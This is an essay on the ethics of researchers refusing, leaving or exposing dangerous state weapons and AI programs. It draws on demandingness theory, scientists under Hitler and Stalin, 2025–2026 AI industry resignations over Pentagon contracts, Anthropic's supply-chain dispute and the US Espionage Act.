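# How far personal cost and danger reduce a researcher's duty to refuse or expose a dangerous state AI program

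## What counts as refusal, and when is a duty too demanding?

In the ethics of science, refusal means declining to start or continue work on a program one judges wrong or dangerous. Chemists and physicists have faced that choice over weapons, and researchers now face it over artificial intelligence that states build or buy for their security. Researchers who refuse can lose their salary or career, and in some countries their freedom or life. In debates about demandingness, philosophers ask how much loss a person can be morally required to accept. One of the best-known cases concerns an unemployed chemist.

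The philosopher Bernard Williams invented the case of George for Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973). George has just finished his doctorate and cannot find work, partly because his poor health limits the jobs he can do. His wife supports the household, and the strain is hurting their small children most. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George says he cannot accept because he opposes such weapons. The older chemist replies that the research will continue without him, and that the job will go to a contemporary of George's who has no scruples and would probably push the research harder. Alarm at that rival's zeal is part of the reason for the offer. George's wife sees nothing particularly wrong with the work.

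A utilitarian, who judges an act by its total consequences for everyone's welfare, would tell George to take the job because his family would gain and the weapons would be developed more slowly. Williams disagreed. He argued that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, as opposed to what other people will do if we stand aside. He thought it absurd to ask a man to drop a conviction on which he has built his life because someone else's plans have changed which choice has the best consequences. Much of the case's difficulty comes from the rival, who illustrates a problem that any refuser faces. This problem is replaceability, the degree to which someone else would do the same work if one refused.

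Williams used the story to complain that utilitarianism asks too much of George. Thomas Hurka, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives* (2024), points out that this is only part of what troubles us about it. George thinks that taking the job would be wrong for him or anyone, not merely that he may turn it down. If he is right, the demanding duty is the duty to refuse, and his children share the burden. Hurka's definition of a demanding morality allows for this, since it covers large benefits that a person must forgo as well as large sacrifices that a person must make. A prohibition can therefore be very demanding. If the ban on deliberately killing an innocent person holds, someone who can stay alive only by breaking it must accept death.

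### Four things a researcher can do

Williams conceded that invented examples arbitrarily limit the choices open to the people in them, and that critics might object to George's case in particular for this reason. He wrote that anyone who thought this seriously weakened the examples would have to rework them in a richer form. George can only say yes or no, while a working scientist usually has more options.

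The simplest form of refusal is turning down the job, as George does. Someone already on the staff can also refuse a single task and keep the job. Exit is refusal by resigning or leaving the country. If George had taken the post and learned a year later that the army meant to use his compound on a city, he could have resigned and, if the state allowed it, emigrated. Exposure means passing information about a program to an outside authority, the press, the public or another state, which George could have done while still employed or long afterwards. Partial non-cooperation means staying in a program but doing less work than it asks, or different work.

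Partial non-cooperation is closer to the original story than it seems, because the older chemist wants George to take the weapons job and work slowly rather than do it well.

The four acts have different effects. Refusal and exit deprive the program of one researcher, which matters a great deal if the researcher's skills are rare but little if a replacement is ready. Exposure can stop work the researcher has no part in, but it requires evidence, which may be secret by law. Partial non-cooperation draws the least attention, but it leaves some of the researcher's work in the product, and outsiders can hardly tell it from ordinary slowness. A researcher can therefore have a duty to do one of these things without having a duty to do the others. George may have to turn the job down without having to write to a newspaper, and theorists of cost limits disagree about whether personal loss weighs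 equally against both.

An AI researcher may find it harder than George did to recognise when an employer is part of a national AI program, meaning AI development or deployment that a state runs, directs or contracts for in pursuit of security or supremacy. Some of this work is done in government laboratories. The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024, updated 2026) describes the Genesis Mission, which joins the computing power, data and AI of the US national laboratories in a single system to "secure technological leadership". *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission* (Horwath, 2026) reports that these two nuclear weapons laboratories lead 13 of its projects, including some on fusion energy and nuclear fuel. Private companies do other work under contract. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed Pentagon contracts in July 2025 worth up to $200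 million each, and *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that their prototypes became the basis of tools now running on classified networks. Such ties can end quickly. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the Pentagon was preparing to take all its classified work off Anthropic's models within weeks.

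### What it can cost, and whom

| Cost | Forms it can take | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|
| Money and career | Lost pay, no references, a field that no longer hires the person | The researcher, and anyone who lives on the researcher's income |
| Prosecution | A trial, legal bills, a fine, a criminal record | The researcher, with the household sharing the expense |
| Prison or death | A sentence, a camp, execution, murder | The researcher, and a family that loses a parent or partner |
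| Harm to relatives | Dismissal, a travel ban or arrest for a spouse, parent or child | People who may have had no say in the decision |

George risks only the costs in the first row, and even there part of the bill goes to his children.

Hurka explains that when philosophers ask whether a duty is too demanding, they count only losses to the person who has the duty, or perhaps to someone close to that person. If morality lets a bystander decline to die for two strangers, the strangers' deaths do not make that permission too demanding on them. Likewise, a researcher's lost salary counts against a duty to expose a program, while the deaths the program may cause are the reason for the duty.

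Relatives fit this scheme badly. One can treat a daughter's arrest as part of her father's own loss, since he cares about her more than about almost anything else, or as an injury to a person he has a separate duty to protect. The difference can determine whether he is permitted or required to put her first. Hurka notes that when a parent can save either his child or two strangers, one view is that he may choose the child, and another is that he must.

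Some philosophers would also count losing the freedom to decide the main course of one's own life as a personal cost. On this view, a physicist who has to give up physics loses something even if a bank pays her twice as much.

### Duty, and what lies beyond it

A duty is something it is wrong not to do, such as repaying a loan. Moral philosophers long sorted acts into the obligatory, the permitted and the forbidden, but in 1958 J. O. Urmson objected that heroic acts fit none of these classes. His example was a soldier who throws himself on a live grenade to save the others. The act is admirable, but a soldier who did not do it would have done nothing wrong. Such acts are called supererogatory, which David Heyd's *Supererogation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2002) traces to the Latin for paying out more than one owes. Heyd adds that people who act heroically often say they only did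 what they had to, though they would probably not expect the same of everyone else in their place. A scientist's own account of refusing is therefore weak evidence of whether the refusal was a duty or went beyond it.

Some philosophers deny that any act goes beyond duty. They argue that if an act is good, there is a reason to do it, and if it is the best act available, that reason is decisive. Luther and Calvin held a religious version of this view, in which God demands so much that even a martyr does no more than he owes. On this view, a scientist who goes to prison for exposing a program has done what anybody in that position ought to do, and colleagues who stayed silent have failed in their duty. Heyd sets out the usual reply, which is that "ought" can either recommend an act or require it. "You ought to see the exhibition" is a recommendation, while "you ought to attend the faculty meeting"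 can state an obligation. Even if somebody ought to expose a certain program, it may take further argument to show that one particular engineer has a duty to do so.

The cost limit is the level of personal loss beyond which an act is no longer a duty and becomes heroism. Peter Singer's example of a child drowning in a pond illustrates this. A passer-by must wade in, though it will dirty his clothes. Few people would be as sure of that if he would lose both legs in the rescue, so the limit lies somewhere between those two losses.

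A promise can greatly increase the personal cost that a duty can demand. York (2024), in *Moral Demandingness and Modal Demandingness*, imagines a village whose people take turns keeping watch at night. They agree that a guard who sees attackers will blow a horn, although the sound will draw the attackers to the guard first. York argues that when attackers come, the guard has to blow the horn, even at the risk of her life. She has slept safely while others kept watch, and they now depend on her.

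Justification and excuse apply later, once someone has acted and has to answer for it. A justified act was not wrong, while an excused act was wrong but the agent is less to blame for it, or not to blame at all. J. L. Austin's *A Plea for Excuses* (1956) illustrates the difference with two explanations for dropping a tea-tray. "An emotional storm was about to break out" is a justification, because the speaker claims that dropping the tray was right in the circumstances. "There was a wasp" is an excuse. Austin warned that few excuses clear a person entirely, and that most only make a bad position somewhat better. He added that someone who pleads that he had no choice may be offering either an excuse or a justification, and may still accept responsibility.

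### Three meanings of "it cost too much"

A researcher might work for five years on a program she thinks is dangerous and later say that refusing would have demanded too much of her. Her listeners may not notice that this can mean three different things.

She may mean that she had no duty to refuse. On this view, the program's danger gave her a moral reason to refuse, but she would have lost too much for that reason to become an obligation. York quotes the philosopher Brian McElwee's version of this idea, in which no competing consideration outweighs the moral reasons for an act, yet they create no obligation simply because the agent would lose too much. John Rawls similarly held that heroic acts would normally be duties if it were not for the loss or risk to the person who does them. If this is what she means, she did nothing wrong by staying, and a colleague who walked out went beyond duty.

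Or she may mean that she had the duty but something outweighed it. Hurka distinguishes two things that could have done so. One is a reason that can itself require action, such as a reason to protect her own good. If that reason was stronger, she ought to have stayed, and leaving would have been a mistake. Many people find this hard to believe of a brave refusal. The other is a mere permission to look after herself, which can cancel the requirement to refuse without requiring her to stay. In that case she was free to stay or leave, and leaving would have been admirable.

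An outweighed duty also keeps some force. A man who misses an appointment with a friend because his son is ill is right to miss it, but he still owes the friend a phone call. Similarly, a researcher whose duty to refuse is outweighed might still owe something less demanding, such as an honest answer when a safety inspector asks.

The third meaning is that she did wrong but has an excuse. Fear, exhaustion or a threat against her family would affect how harshly others may judge her, but the act would still be wrong. Philosophers who defend very demanding moralities sometimes argue in a related way that a person who falls short through unavoidable ignorance, or while following sensible rules, acts wrongly but without blame. Critics answer that they were asking what morality requires, and that removing the blame doesn't change the requirement. An older view, which Heyd traces to Thomas Aquinas,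 is that most people have an excuse for falling short of the highest standard because human beings are weak. Heyd objects that this either lets people choose their own duties or sorts them into moral classes. In a laboratory, this view would hold brave researchers to a duty to refuse while always excusing timid ones.

Which of the three she means affects what she can advise others to do. Suppose a younger colleague with the same doubts and debts asks her what to do. If she had no duty, or if something outweighed it, she can tell him in good conscience that he may stay as she did. If she has only an excuse, she can ask him to understand her, but she cannot recommend that he do the same.

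## What happened to scientists who refused or resisted under Hitler and Stalin?

Whether it is too much to ask a scientist to refuse depends partly on what has happened to those who did. The most famous case from Stalin's Soviet Union is the physicist Pyotr Kapitsa, who left the atomic bomb project in December 1945 and lost his institute eight months later. *Pyotr Kapitza, octogenarian dissident* (Spruch, 1979) introduced him to American readers as still outspoken after years of working under house arrest. According to the Russian Academy of Sciences' *Pyotr Leonidovich Kapitza*, on the website of the institute he founded, he refused to develop nuclear weapons under Lavrenty Beria, the former secret police chief who ran the project. Kapitsa's letters to Soviet leaders, published in Moscow in 1989, complicate this heroic picture.

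### Kapitsa's detention

Kapitsa went to Cambridge in 1921 to work under Ernest Rutherford, who later obtained the money to build him a laboratory. He kept his Soviet citizenship and from 1926 went home almost every year. Kozhevnikov (1991), in *Piotr Kapitza and Stalin's government*, recounts that Kapitsa travelled to see his mother and some colleagues in August 1934, and that when he prepared to return to England, officials told him he could not leave. The physicist George Gamow, who had stayed abroad the year before, had advised him against the trip. Kapitsa suspected that he was detained because of Gamow's departure, his own value in a war, and a false report that he did military work for the British.

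Kapitsa's wife Anna went back to their sons in England and spent a year appealing for his release. Police agents openly followed him, and colleagues told him they approved of his detention. Officials sometimes threatened him with jail or worse, according to David Joravsky in *The New York Review of Books* (1985), and one remarked that it would be a pity to shoot such a good scientist. Kapitsa replied that he would give advice when ordered to, but that nobody could order Beethoven to write a good symphony. He refused to announce in the Soviet press that he had stayed for reasons of his own, and he threatened to give up physics and study physiology with Ivan Pavlov.

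Pyotr Kapitsa had some bargaining power because the state wanted discoveries from him and could not get them by locking him in a laboratory. In December 1934 the government decided to build him an institute in Moscow, and it later bought copies of his Cambridge equipment. He resumed research in the autumn of 1936. Holding out had won him good working conditions but not permission to leave, and he did not see Cambridge again until 1966.

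Kapitsa wrote persistently to the country's rulers, sending 45 letters to Stalin alone. Some letters asked for the release of arrested colleagues, and he helped to free several, including the theorist Lev Landau. He could do nothing for others, such as the astronomer Boris Gerasimovich, whom the secret police shot in 1937. He argued that the country needed the arrested man's work, and never wrote that an arrest was unjust in principle. That habit matters for interpreting what he later wrote about the bomb.

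### The letters against Beria

After Hiroshima, Stalin put Beria in charge of a Special Committee to build a Soviet bomb. Only two of its nine members were scientists, Kapitsa and Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head. Kapitsa was at the height of his official career. He had invented a process for making oxygen cheaply, ran the government department that applied it, and had just become a Hero of Socialist Labour, the highest civilian honour.

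On 3 October 1945 Kapitsa wrote to Stalin that men like Beria should begin to learn respect for scientists. He argued that scientists would sooner or later have to hold the rank that the patriarch of the church once held beside the emperor. He asked to give up his administrative posts, including his place in the bomb project. He also had a recent grievance unrelated to the bomb. At a meeting on the oxygen industry, Beria had read out parts of a complaint against him by a rival administrator, M. K. Sukov, and had then proposed Sukov as Kapitsa's deputy.

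Stalin did not answer, and on 25 November Kapitsa wrote again, this time only about the bomb. He complained that Beria waved the conductor's baton without understanding the score. He wanted one person to make the decisions, scientists to countersign administrators' orders, and the project to look for a quicker and cheaper route than the American one. Most of his colleagues disagreed, and he felt responsible for work he had no power to do his way, so he asked "very insistently" to be released. In a postscript he asked Stalin to show Beria the letter. Stalin released him in December.

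Kapitsa does not object to a Soviet bomb in these letters. David Holloway in *The New York Review of Books* (1990) concludes that Kapitsa opposed Beria's management and the policy of copying the United States, but not the weapon itself. Kozhevnikov goes further and suggests that Kapitsa's offers to resign may have been a way of asking for more control. He points to Kapitsa's advice to choose leaders for their achievements rather than their promises, which repeated a common criticism of Kurchatov. Kapitsa's son Sergei said in PBS's *Interview Transcript Sergei Kapitsa* that his father and Beria "were rivals".

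Kapitsa's later words and actions make it unlikely that his complaints to Stalin about management disguised a moral objection to the bomb. The letters alone cannot rule this out, since he always argued from the interests of the state, even when he was trying to save a friend's life, and a defender of the legend could reply that nobody would tell Stalin the bomb was wrong. But at a Pugwash conference, where scientists from both sides discussed disarmament, Kapitsa told the American physicist Herbert York that he had not opposed the project on principle. He said that his country had to have the bomb once the Americans had it, and that he had stayed out because the project's chiefs gave his institute an unsuitable part of the work. After his dismissal he worked on energy beams for shooting down aircraft and missiles, and he wrote to Stalin and other leaders about the military value of his research.

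Some evidence points the other way. Nikita Khrushchev recalled that Kapitsa turned down military work again in the 1950s because secrecy would stop him from publishing, but that too is an objection to the conditions of the work. Kapitsa did refuse, and it took courage, but he was defending the authority of scientists and his own standing among them. The institute's statement is accurate if "under Beria" is read as the reason he refused.

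Beria helped create the legend. Holloway writes that Stalin showed Beria the November letter, and that Beria then spread the story that Kapitsa was unpatriotic and did not want to work on the bomb. This was a dangerous accusation in Moscow, but some people in the West took it as proof of a moral stand against nuclear weapons.

### Dismissal and the years at the dacha

At first Kapitsa lost only his seats on the bomb project's committees. But Kurchatov's notes (1946) of a meeting with Stalin, Beria and Vyacheslav Molotov on 25 January record misgivings about whether Kapitsa and three other leading physicists were working for the good of the Motherland. The other three had not resigned in protest, so a scientist could evidently attract this suspicion without refusing. Stalin also told Kurchatov not to look for cheap ways of doing the work, the opposite of what Kapitsa had recommended two months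 earlier.

In April 1946 Stalin wrote to Kapitsa for the only time and mentioned that they might meet. According to Holloway, this alarmed Beria, who asked for permission to arrest Kapitsa. Stalin answered, "I will remove him for you, but don't you touch him." A state commission had just reported favourably on Kapitsa's newest oxygen apparatus. The government now told it to examine all his oxygen work and added new members, including three engineers whom Kapitsa regarded as scientific opponents. This time the commission found German machines more economical. In August Stalin signed the decree that dismissed Kapitsa from his institute, and Sukov took over the oxygen department. Officially, Kapitsa lost his posts over his oxygen work, not for leaving the bomb project.

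Kapitsa's Moscow home stood on the institute's land, so he moved to his dacha outside the city and set up a small laboratory there. Joravsky, relying on a Soviet biography, calls this house arrest. Whether it was depends on how strictly one uses the term, since Kapitsa held teaching posts at Moscow University for most of the time until January 1950, when he lost the last of them after staying away from the celebrations of Stalin's seventieth birthday. The pressure on Kapitsa also made his son abandon aerodynamics for research on magnetism.

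Kapitsa began to recover his position in 1953, after Stalin's death and Beria's arrest, and became director of his institute again in 1955. He had spent more than eight years without the institute, but he had not gone to prison.

### Von Laue, who stayed out of weapons work

Max von Laue, who won the 1914 Nobel Prize in Physics, is the usual German example of a physicist who kept his distance from both the regime and its weapons. In September 1933, a few months after Hitler took power, he opened a physics conference in Würzburg with a speech about the persecution of Galileo, and his audience understood that he was also talking about Einstein. Hoffmann and Walker (2004), in *The German Physical Society Under National Socialism*, describe how the speech helped defeat Johannes Stark, a Nobel laureate and Hitler supporter who wanted to run German physics. The next spring von Laue published an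 admiring obituary of Fritz Haber, a chemist who had resigned when the government ordered him to dismiss his Jewish staff.

In *My Development as a Physicist*, von Laue writes that the ministry reprimanded him for both the speech and the obituary, and he makes light of it. Hoffmann and Walker write that he was not disciplined for the Würzburg speech, which fits his account if a reprimand does not count as discipline. He took greater risks in private. He smuggled out reports that helped colleagues find posts abroad, and he once drove a man who feared arrest over the Czech border. In 1937 he sent his only son to America to keep him from having to fight for Hitler.

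Von Laue's defiance had more serious consequences in 1943. Graham (2025) recounts in *'He did not want me growing up in a country run by gangsters'* that von Laue criticised the regime while lecturing in Stockholm, although a friend had warned him of the danger, and that the education ministry then pressed him to give up teaching in Berlin. Von Laue himself says only that he retired a year early and had agreed to it.

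It is much harder to find a moment when von Laue refused to work on a weapon. He was acting director of the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physics, which the army took over at the start of the war for research on nuclear fission. The army installed one of its own physicists, Kurt Diebner, as director (Walker 2014, *Eine Waffenschmiede*). Von Laue spent the war on research without military use, including a book on X-ray diffraction. In his memoir, he mentions neither an order to join the uranium work nor a refusal. He was almost sixty in 1939 and was not a nuclear physicist, so perhaps nobody asked him. When the Allies interned him in England with the uranium scientists, he called it a "completely undeserved honor" to be counted among them.

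The regime ordered few German physicists to build a bomb, because it decided in 1942 that it could not have one in time. Gottstein (2016) writes in *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project* that Heisenberg, the uranium project's best-known member, was relieved that this spared him a choice between obeying and risking his life.

Admirers have slightly embellished von Laue's story, as they did Kapitsa's. The obituary *Max von Laue* (Ewald, 1960), written by a physicist who had known him for almost fifty years, praises his address at a forbidden memorial meeting for Haber in 1934. The meeting took place in 1935, and Hoffmann and Walker do not list von Laue among the speakers. His 1934 tribute to Haber was a printed obituary.

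He could probably have left Germany. After the war he said he had stayed because he did not want to take a post abroad from someone who needed it more, and because he wanted to help rebuild when the regime fell. Almost nobody in his position gave up a post voluntarily. Hoffmann and Walker count Erwin Schrödinger among the very few German physicists who resigned when they did not have to, and even he did not protest openly.

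### Meitner, who left and later refused

Lise Meitner, an Austrian of Jewish descent who worked in Berlin with the chemist Otto Hahn, fled Germany because her life was in danger, not because of a weapons program. *A Review Essay* on Patricia Rife's biography relates that the regime took away her professorship in 1933 but she stayed at her institute for five more years. Her Austrian citizenship gave her some protection until Germany annexed Austria in March 1938. Hahn then told her to leave the institute. The regime had meanwhile forbidden well-known scientists to travel abroad, as the Jewish Women's Archive's *Lise Meitner* records, so her reputation made it harder for her to escape.

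Foreign physicists organised Meitner's journey. According to BBC Science Focus' *Lise Meitner*, her Dutch colleague Dirk Coster heard on 11 July that the Netherlands would admit her, and he left Berlin with her two days later. She settled in Stockholm, where the head of the laboratory took little interest in her work and gave her poor facilities. At the end of that year Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found evidence that uranium nuclei split, and Meitner and her nephew Otto Frisch explained what had happened. The Nobel judges nonetheless passed her over. Sime (1998), in *Lise Meitner and the Discovery of Nuclear Fission*, blames racial persecution, fear and opportunism for hiding her share in the discovery.

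During the war, the Allies invited Meitner to join their bomb project. The National Park Service's *Women of the Manhattan Project Lise Meitner* dates the invitation to 1942, though biographers usually put it in 1943. She answered, "I will have nothing to do with a bomb!" Of all the refusals discussed here, hers was the most plainly about the weapon itself. It was also among the safest, because she was in a neutral country and the governments that had asked her had no wish to punish her. She did give up the chance to leave a laboratory where she could do little for one full of old colleagues, including her nephew. Her earlier escape from Berlin was far more dangerous, but she was saving herself then and had no program to refuse.

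### Three who warned the enemy

Hans Ferdinand Mayer, Fritz Houtermans and Paul Rosbaud chose exposure, which in wartime Germany was treason and could mean execution.

Mayer, a physicist, directed a research laboratory at the electrical company Siemens. On a business trip to Norway in November 1939, he borrowed a typewriter at his hotel, wrote down what he knew about German weapons and posted the pages anonymously to the British legation in Oslo. The pages, now known as the Oslo Report, covered radar, rockets, guided weapons and a fuse that would set off a shell near its target. Mayer also enclosed a sample component. British officials suspected a hoax, partly because some details were wrong. R. V. Jones, a young physicist in British intelligence, thought the report was genuine and consulted it throughout the war as new German devices appeared.

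The Gestapo arrested Mayer in 1943 for listening to the BBC and speaking against the regime, and he spent the rest of the war in concentration camps. The Gestapo never learned that he had written the report, which was a much more serious offence.

Houtermans had already suffered under Stalin when he took his risk under Hitler. He was a German communist who left the country in 1933 and later joined the physics institute in Kharkov where Kapitsa had been a consultant. The Soviet secret police arrested him in 1937, forced a confession out of him and handed him to the Gestapo in 1940. Von Laue helped get him released and found him a job in a private laboratory in Berlin.

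In the spring of 1941 Houtermans gave Fritz Reiche, a Jewish physicist about to emigrate to America, a message that many German physicists were working on a uranium bomb, that Heisenberg was trying to delay the work but could not do so forever, and that the Americans should hurry. Reiche delivered it, and in April a colleague in Princeton passed it to the head of the American government's uranium committee. There is little sign that it changed American plans, and it made the German bomb seem closer than it was. Later that year Houtermans wrote a paper showing that a reactor could produce a new element suitable for a bomb, so he contributed to the research he had warned about.

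Rosbaud, a scientific editor at the Berlin publisher Springer, knew most of Germany's leading physicists. His wife was Jewish, and in 1938 he got her and their daughter to Britain. He returned to Berlin and passed information to British intelligence during the war. His biographer Arnold Kramish credits him with reports on German rockets and the failure of the uranium project. Historians have trouble checking how much he supplied because the British secret service has kept its files closed. The Gestapo did not catch him, and he moved to England after the war.

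### Fame, replaceability and timing

Fame almost certainly helped Kapitsa, since a less famous man who insulted Beria in writing would hardly have kept a dacha and a university post. But Holloway suggests that he may also have owed his survival to Stalin's wish to show Beria who was in charge, and no scientist could count on that. Fame did not save Lev Shubnikov, who ran the low-temperature laboratory in Kharkov and had an international reputation. He and other physicists there had resisted the spread of military work in their institute, and in November 1937 the secret police shot him and two colleagues on charges that included sabotage. Fame also made states more determined to keep scientists, as Kapitsa and Meitner both found when they tried to leave. Mayer and Rosbaud depended instead on nobody suspecting them.

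The refusals had little visible effect on the weapons. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949 without Kapitsa, and Los Alamos built one without Meitner. Both projects had many other able physicists who could do the work. Mayer's case was different because no other German engineer is known to have sent the British such a list. If the reason for accepting a great risk is the harm one can prevent, Mayer had a stronger reason to act than Kapitsa had to resign. Mayer could not have known this when he posted the letter, and the British nearly failed to use what he sent.

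Acting early usually carried less personal risk. Meitner could have taken a train out of Germany openly in 1933, and she wrote after the war that she had been wrong not to. Von Laue was only reprimanded for his Galileo speech, which he gave while the regime was still new, but his remarks in Stockholm ten years later hastened the end of his teaching. Kapitsa's last free choice was whether to board the train to Leningrad in 1934. But people who act early also know less. Fission was unknown in 1933, so leaving then could not have been a refusal by Meitner to work on a bomb.

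These cases are a poor guide to the odds a resister faced, because they are the ones that left papers. Kapitsa kept copies of his letters, and an assistant preserved and published them. Von Laue's son kept his father's letters. Jones identified Mayer only in the 1950s and kept the name secret at Mayer's request, so the public didn't learn it until 1989, nine years after Mayer's death. A technician who refused a task in 1937 and died in a camp probably left nothing except a police file that describes him as a saboteur. Holloway thinks that anyone who had tried to dissent openly in the 1930s, as the physicist Andrei Sakharov later did, "would have disappeared at once".

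Because some refusals are missing from the record, the known cases could understate or overstate the danger. If most of the missing refusers ended up in camps, refusal was more dangerous than the famous examples suggest. But some people must have pleaded ill health, asked for a transfer or let a deadline pass without any recorded punishment. Post-war trials collected testimony from hundreds of otherwise unknown men about Germans who refused to shoot civilians, but historians have no comparable evidence about refusals in laboratories.

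## What does refusal or exposure cost in a liberal democracy?

In a liberal democracy, a researcher can legally leave a weapons program, though she gives up her pay and perhaps her career in the field. If she gives a newspaper a classified document from the program, she commits a crime that in the United States carries up to ten years in prison per count. A company's own safety tests are usually secret only by contract, so an employee who reveals them risks dismissal and a lawsuit more than prison.

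### Leaving Google over the Pentagon contract

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has said that the sale agreement ruled out military and intelligence use of its technology. In February 2025 Google removed the bans on weapons and surveillance from its AI principles. A year later the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to accept "all lawful use" of their models, which would prevent them from separately banning use for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. In April 2026 news came out that Google had signed a classified agreement with the Pentagon.

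Alex Turner, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, spent months trying to prevent Google's deal with the Pentagon, as he recounts in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*. He wrote a 25-page proposal with contract terms and oversight rules that Google could have offered the Pentagon instead. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, passed it to policy staff. Junior employees reviewed it, but their seniors never replied. A few weeks later, Turner learned from a Signal group that Google had signed. He left on 9 June and was unemployed when he published his account. He wrote that leaving was not a hard decision, because after the signing he could no longer make himself work.

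According to Turner's longer essay, *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), Google ignored a large petition by other employees against its work for the immigration agencies, so he looked for another kind of pressure. He thought executives would accept the loss of a hundred ordinary engineers but might listen if about ten hard-to-replace ones were ready to quit. He focused on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had signed a 2018 pledge against autonomous weapons. Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, a rival company that was resisting the Pentagon's terms. Turner also wanted him to threaten to resign. He guesses that Dean never did, because he thinks such a threat would have won at least a few binding limits. That may overrate Dean's influence, since Google could have refused and risked his leaving.

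By August, Dean was leaving anyway to start a company. Google's chief executive had met him and his partners several times to try to keep them. No public evidence connects his departure with the contract, but his departure shows how little a star researcher risks by leaving. Someone in Dean's position has more influence over the employer than a junior engineer does, and less to fear from losing the job. What he would lose by leaving, and the chance that someone else would do the work instead, are therefore weaker reasons for him to stay than they would be for the engineer.

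Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind in London, took longer to leave. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, reports that she joined in 2023 to work on routing power through electricity grids. She began to doubt the company when she learned about Project Nimbus, a contract that supplies AI tools to Israel's military. The day after the news of the Pentagon agreement, she stopped working by combining sick leave with holiday, a form of partial non-cooperation that few employers could punish. She resigned in October and urged colleagues in her farewell letter to "stay human".

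Neither departure undid the contract. Turner's account mentions no discipline or legal threat from Google, although he had campaigned openly for months. At least for a researcher with savings whom other laboratories would hire, losing a salary for a while is more like ruining one's clothes to save Singer's drowning child than like losing one's legs to do so. If he is right that a program threatens many lives, it is hard to argue that resigning is too much to ask of him.

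Other employees have more to lose, because technology companies pay staff partly in shares and contracts can make that pay depend on silence. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) note in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that OpenAI backed down only after press coverage, and that the law had offered him little protection.

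Employees who object and stay may lose their jobs anyway. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company gave an unrelated reason, which she disputes. Sayidali and colleagues observe that almost nobody could prove the dismissal was retaliation, and that her coworkers will draw their own conclusions.

Immigration law also gives many researchers more to lose by resigning. An engineer in the United States on an H-1B work visa generally has at most 60 days after a job ends to find another employer, change status or leave the country. She has the same legal right to resign as a citizen, but she may have to take her children out of school and move her household abroad if she does.

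### Anthropic's refusal

A company can refuse on behalf of its staff, so that they don't have to choose between their consciences and their jobs. Anthropic sold its Claude models to the Pentagon under terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The dates below come from a court opinion, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, gave the company three days to accept an "all lawful uses" clause. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared its products a supply-chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon ordered them removed from its systems within 180 days.

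A customer who dislikes a supplier's terms can normally buy elsewhere. The supply-chain label goes further by stopping other companies from using Anthropic's products in their defence work. Turner writes that the label damaged Anthropic's sales to businesses.

The courts have disagreed about whether this was lawful. In August a federal judge in California ruled against the Pentagon, calling its action "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). On 25 September the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different law by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not perform national-security functions (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On that reasoning,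 the government was protecting itself from an unreliable supplier rather than punishing a critic.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case. The full court had reversed panels that sided with the president's administration in three major cases since 2018. The Pentagon could continue removing Claude while the request was pending.

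The penalty has not isolated Anthropic. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's leadership joined five other companies in signing an AI safety accord with President Trump four days after Anthropic lost in the appeals court. The Pentagon also found other AI suppliers. OpenAI announced an agreement on the day Anthropic's deadline expired, and Google signed two months later. Like George in Williams's story, a company that refuses can be replaced. If the September ruling stands, executives at other companies will have a stronger reason to accept the Pentagon's terms, and researchers who object will more often have to refuse alone.

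### Why the Espionage Act has no public-interest defence

A researcher who resigns from a classified program may not be able to tell anyone why. People with US security clearances sign non-disclosure agreements that still bind them after they leave, and breaking those agreements can lead to prosecution.

Congress passed the Espionage Act in June 1917, soon after the United States entered the First World War. Section 793 makes it a felony to willfully give information about national defence to someone not entitled to receive it. If the information was passed by word of mouth, prosecutors must show that the defendant had reason to believe it could injure the United States or help a foreign country. They do not have to show that she wanted either result or that any damage followed. Courts have generally taken "willfully" to mean that the defendant knew she was breaking the law. A separate section,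 added in 1950, covers secrets about codes and intercepted communications.

Under these rules, an engineer on a classified AI program commits the offence if she gives a reporter test results showing that a targeting system mistakes ambulances for missile launchers. A jury would decide whether the results concerned national defence, whether the reporter was entitled to them and whether she knew that he was not. None of these points depends on how many people her warning might save, so judges usually exclude evidence of motive as irrelevant, though they may consider it at sentencing.

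Defendants have tried other defences. In 1988 a federal appeals court rejected a free-speech defence by Samuel Morison, a naval analyst who had sent satellite photographs of a Soviet shipyard to a magazine. The necessity defence, which can excuse someone who breaks into a cabin to survive a blizzard, requires that the defendant had no lawful alternative. Prosecutors can answer that she could have gone to an inspector general, who is an agency's internal watchdog, or to a congressional committee.

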